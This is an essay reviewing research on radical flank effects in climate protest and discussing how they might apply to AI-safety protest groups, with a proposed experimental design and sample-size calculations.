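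In both experiments, reading about radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by a small amount, about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more strongly about 54 times in 100. The radical group lost much more support than the moderate group gained, with its support falling by almost one point out of 7 in the first experiment.

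Simpson and colleagues also varied the first group's goals, for example between better conditions on farms and a complete end to eating animals. The group's tactics affected how much people supported the moderate group, but its goals made no significant difference. The tactics seem to have worked as the contrast account predicts. People who had read about the stone-throwers rated the moderate climate group's tactics as less radical (15 out of 100 instead of 19) and identified with the group more. The effect was similar among Republicans and Democrats, and support for climate policy didn't fall.

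The causes were familiar, although the groups were new to everyone. The radical flank also damaged property or used or advocated violence, which none of the AI blockades and hunger strikes did. A hunger striker contrasts less with a lobbyist than someone who throws bottles at cars, so any gain for the lobbyist would probably be smaller.

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect in *The Radical Flank*, but the explanation for it is puzzling. Their experiment used a fictional British university that was cutting the sustainable food at its catered events, and two fictional groups that opposed the change. PlanetVeg held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. SuperGreens either did something similar or harassed people who ignored its petition and injured a security guard. Among 485 British participants, support for PlanetVeg was 3.36 out of 7 when SuperGreens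 was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent, a gain of 0.5 standard deviations.

But participants thought PlanetVeg slightly more extreme when SuperGreens was violent (2.32 out of 7, compared with 2.08 otherwise). If the gain came from PlanetVeg looking less radical by comparison, this rating should have fallen. Participants did identify more with PlanetVeg, perhaps because the violence made them want to side with the people who behaved well. So there is better evidence that a violent group can help a peaceful one than there is for why this happens.

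The dispute was new to participants because the university was fictional. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to testing an issue people have no preconceptions about, but it isn't very close. Participants first read about the environmental impact of animal products, and would have known that argument anyway. Only about 7% scored at or below neutral on a measure of concern for the environment, so PlanetVeg had an unusually friendly audience.

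In the team's other experiment, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking in a county in Utah. The moderate group gained only 0.16 standard deviations of support when it appeared beside a violent one, which wasn't statistically significant. However, Simpson and colleagues found an effect of almost exactly that size, and this comparison involved only about 300 people, too few to detect such a small effect reliably. Among people already sympathetic to environmentalism, the moderates did get significantly more support when they appeared beside the violent group. The violent group lost support when it appeared beside a peaceful one.

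### Just Stop Oil and the M25

In these experiments people read about both groups within minutes, whereas they hear about a real protest amid all the other news. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, knew the dates in advance, so it had YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the blockade and 1,415 of them again afterwards.

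Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Increased awareness was not linked to more support for climate policies, and if anything was linked to slightly less. It was also not linked to greater willingness to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth.

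There was no control group, and the COP27 climate summit overlapped with the blockade. Social Change Lab replies that the summit should have increased support for climate policy, but awareness of Just Stop Oil didn't predict greater support. That partly answers the concern, but people who followed environmental news more closely that fortnight may have noticed both organisations without either one affecting their view of the other. The survey also gave respondents a short description of each group, which may itself have created a contrast. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) later reported the results in a scientific journal. Simpson also led the 2022 experiments, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

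Just Stop Oil was the most familiar case, with 92% of respondents saying after the blockade that they had heard of it. The true share was probably lower. One of the researchers told a commenter who questioned the figure that about 60% of respondents had also claimed to know an organisation the researchers had made up. Polls may similarly overstate how many people have heard of AI risk.

Other researchers have found weaker effects or none. In the French experiment, the extreme protests didn't raise support for a more moderate climate group. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* covers German news articles and readers' comments about Last Generation, which used disruptive tactics, and the more moderate Fridays for Future. Recent coverage of Last Generation was associated with greater relative support for Fridays for Future in newspapers and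 left-leaning comments, but with less in right-leaning comments. Most of these effects soon faded. Readers on the right may have been less interested in the difference between the two kinds of climate activist, although Simpson and colleagues found no such partisan split in the United States.

### When people can't tell the groups apart

An expensive wine makes a cheaper one look reasonable only if the diner judges them separately. If the expensive one made somebody ill and both came from the same vineyard, the diner would avoid both. Similarly, if people judged a movement's moderates by the actions of its radicals, this guilt by association would reduce support for the moderates, which is a negative radical flank effect.

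Simpson and colleagues expect contrast to weaken, and perhaps reverse, if opponents persuade the public that the two factions are really one group. Their second experiment contains a hint of this. The moderate group gained support partly because people thought that others supported it. Once the researchers allowed for that, the stone-throwing had a negative effect on support for the moderates, which suggests that some of the dislike spilled over. Dasch and colleagues suspect something similar in their American study, where the article explained that the two groups had been one until they disagreed over tactics. The British article mentioned no shared past.

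Most people can probably tell Friends of the Earth from Just Stop Oil because they have heard of both. Fewer know the groups that campaign on AI. Someone who reads a report about Stop AI one week and an interview with PauseAI the next has two similar names and the same warning to go on. The founders of Stop AI met through PauseAI, so a reader who looked further would find a shared past like that of the American groups. Contrast requires people to know how the groups differ, and they don't learn that from stories about a machine uprising.

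People who see AI campaigners as a doomsday cult would find it even harder to distinguish moderates from radicals. A sect member who politely hands out leaflets and one who fasts on the steps would still be seen as part of the same movement, because they share a belief. People with this view may explain a lobbyist's good manners as a way of winning converts. The difference in tactics, which produced the gain in the experiments, would then no longer make the lobbyist look more reasonable.

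The lobbyist and the hunger striker also often agree on the main point, that AI might kill everyone. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, the moderate group always had modest aims, such as teaching people about climate science. A flank's radical goals didn't hurt that group, but this is weak evidence about an AI group whose own central claim sounds extreme. A group such as Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies and says little about extinction, should be easier to tell apart from a supposed sect.

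The film schema may have a different effect because it is mainly about the danger. It includes rebels who fight the machines but hardly any people who write to their representatives. Someone who sees a protest as film fantasy may think the danger is silly, and then even a well-behaved lobbyist who warns of it looks silly too. Someone else may find the hunger striker oddly heroic and the lobbyist dull.

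A rough calculation shows how few people have to merge the groups for the moderate one to lose. Suppose that onlookers who can tell the lobbyist from the hunger striker become more supportive of the lobbyist by 0.14 standard deviations, as in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. Suppose that those who can't tell them apart blame the lobbyist for the tactics as well. In the first experiment, radical tactics cost the radical group about 0.49 standard deviations of support. If a share *p* of onlookers merge the groups, the average change in support for the lobbyist is

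0.14 × (1 − *p*) − 0.49 × *p*.

This is zero when *p* is about 22%. If merging harms the lobbyist only half as much, the break-even share is about 36%. These figures aren't forecasts, because the 0.14 already includes any participants who merged the groups, and a hunger strike should repel people less than blood and entrails do. But even if most people see two groups, the minority who see one sect could cancel the gain.

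Moderate groups can try to prevent this by making clear how they differ from radicals. The suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat. After the attack, the group "unequivocally" condemned all violence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Simpson and colleagues think that a public break like this could strengthen the contrast, though they didn't test it. It may also draw readers' attention to a connection they had never noticed.

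### What a familiar story could do for a protester

A familiar image of the cause may also help radical protest. Someone who blockades a factory over an obscure chemical has only a few seconds of a passer-by's attention to explain what the chemical does, whom it harms and how. A protester outside an AI company can skip most of this, because the passer-by already knows a story in which machines destroy humanity. The protester only has to show that somebody takes it seriously, and a two-week hunger strike shows that without further explanation.

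Vandeweerdt's result on salience fits this argument. Readers who already knew about climate change needed only one article about a disruptive protest to think of the environment as one of Britain's top problems. If AI protest works the same way, it could remind people of a danger they know of but rarely think about. New information would then matter less than it would for an obscure cause.

The argument depends on the passer-by assuming that the striker is sane and has a reason. A hunger strike is strong evidence of sincerity, but members of sects are sincere too. Someone who expects fanatics could take the strike as proof of fanaticism, and the longer it went on, the stronger the proof would seem. The image people have in mind therefore matters, because those who think of the film may need no explanation from the protester, while those who think of a cult already have one that discredits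 the protester.

A cause's popularity may matter as well as its familiarity. Commenters doubted that Social Change Lab's results would apply to causes with little public support, such as animal rights. AI campaigners are in a better position, since most Americans in the autumn of 2026 already wanted AI companies to slow down.

### What the three hypotheses predict

The accounts of how people interpret AI protest make different predictions about someone who is reminded of a film or a cult just before reading about a protest.

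On the fresh-impression hypothesis, the reminder should make no difference to how the protest affects support for a moderate group.

If the assimilation hypothesis is right, a reminder of doomsday cults should shrink the moderate group's gain from the protest or turn it into a loss. Readers should also attribute beliefs to the lobbyist that weren't in the article, such as a date for the end of the world. A reminder of films could reduce or increase the gain, depending on whether it makes the danger look ridiculous or means the protester doesn't have to explain it.

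The replacement hypothesis predicts that reminding people of *The Terminator* will have little effect, while reminding them of the Hugging Face break-in should have more, probably by making the protesters' alarm seem justified.

A test that reminded people only of films and cults couldn't distinguish the fresh-impression hypothesis from the replacement hypothesis, since both predict no effect. The test would also need to remind people of a real incident.

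### The missing experiment

In the simplest version of the experiment, researchers randomly assign people to four groups. Half read a news report about a blockade or hunger strike at an AI company, and the other half read an unrelated report of similar length. Within each half, some people first see a cue that brings a film or a cult to mind, and the rest don't. Everyone then reads the same description of an invented moderate group that lobbies for safety testing, and says how much they support it.

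The quantity to measure is the interaction, which is how much the cue changes the effect of the protest:

(support with protest and cue − support with cue only) − (support with protest only − support with neither).

A paragraph about doomsday cults may make people less friendly to any AI group, whether or not they read about a protest. The design cancels out this direct effect because the cue appears on both sides of the first bracket.

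Interactions are expensive to detect. Suppose each of the four groups has *n* people, and measure support in standard deviations. Chance variation in one group's average has a variance of 1/*n*. The interaction combines four averages, so its variance is 4/*n* and its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is 2/√*n*. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true effect has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. For an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations,

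0.2 = 2.8 × 2/√*n*, so √*n* = 28 and *n* = 784.

That makes 3,136 people in all, four times the 784 needed to detect a simple difference of 0.2 between two groups.

An interaction of 0.2 is also fairly large for this subject. It would turn the gain of 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found into a loss of 0.06. If the cue only cancelled the gain, the interaction would be 0.14, and researchers would need 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 in total. Testing the film, the cult and the break-in as separate cues, along with no cue, would take eight groups and 6,272 people even to detect an interaction of 0.2. These samples are large but realistic. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered survey experiment on AI with 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy.

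The cue is the weakest part of the design. If it had no effect, the result would be as ambiguous as Young and Carpenter's, because even participants who aren't given the cue know the films. Researchers could therefore ask additional participants to read about a protest against an invented danger not associated with any film or sect, with the same tactics and the same kind of moderate group. A large difference between the two causes would suggest that the existing image matters, although an invented danger would differ from AI in other ways too.

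Researchers should also check whether people distinguish between the groups. They could ask participants which group organised the blockade and how alike they think the beliefs of the groups' members are. If the cult cue works by merging the groups in people's minds, it should increase the number who get the first question wrong or answer "very alike" to the second. An open question about what the protest brought to mind would capture interpretations the researchers had not anticipated.

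Simpson and colleagues suspect that contrast is strongest when people meet both groups within minutes of each other, and that after a longer gap people are more likely to extend their dislike of the radical group to the moderate one. Most people who see a clip of a hunger strike won't hear from a lobbyist until weeks later, if at all. A study could better reflect this by surveying some participants again a month after they read about the protest and introducing the moderate group only then.
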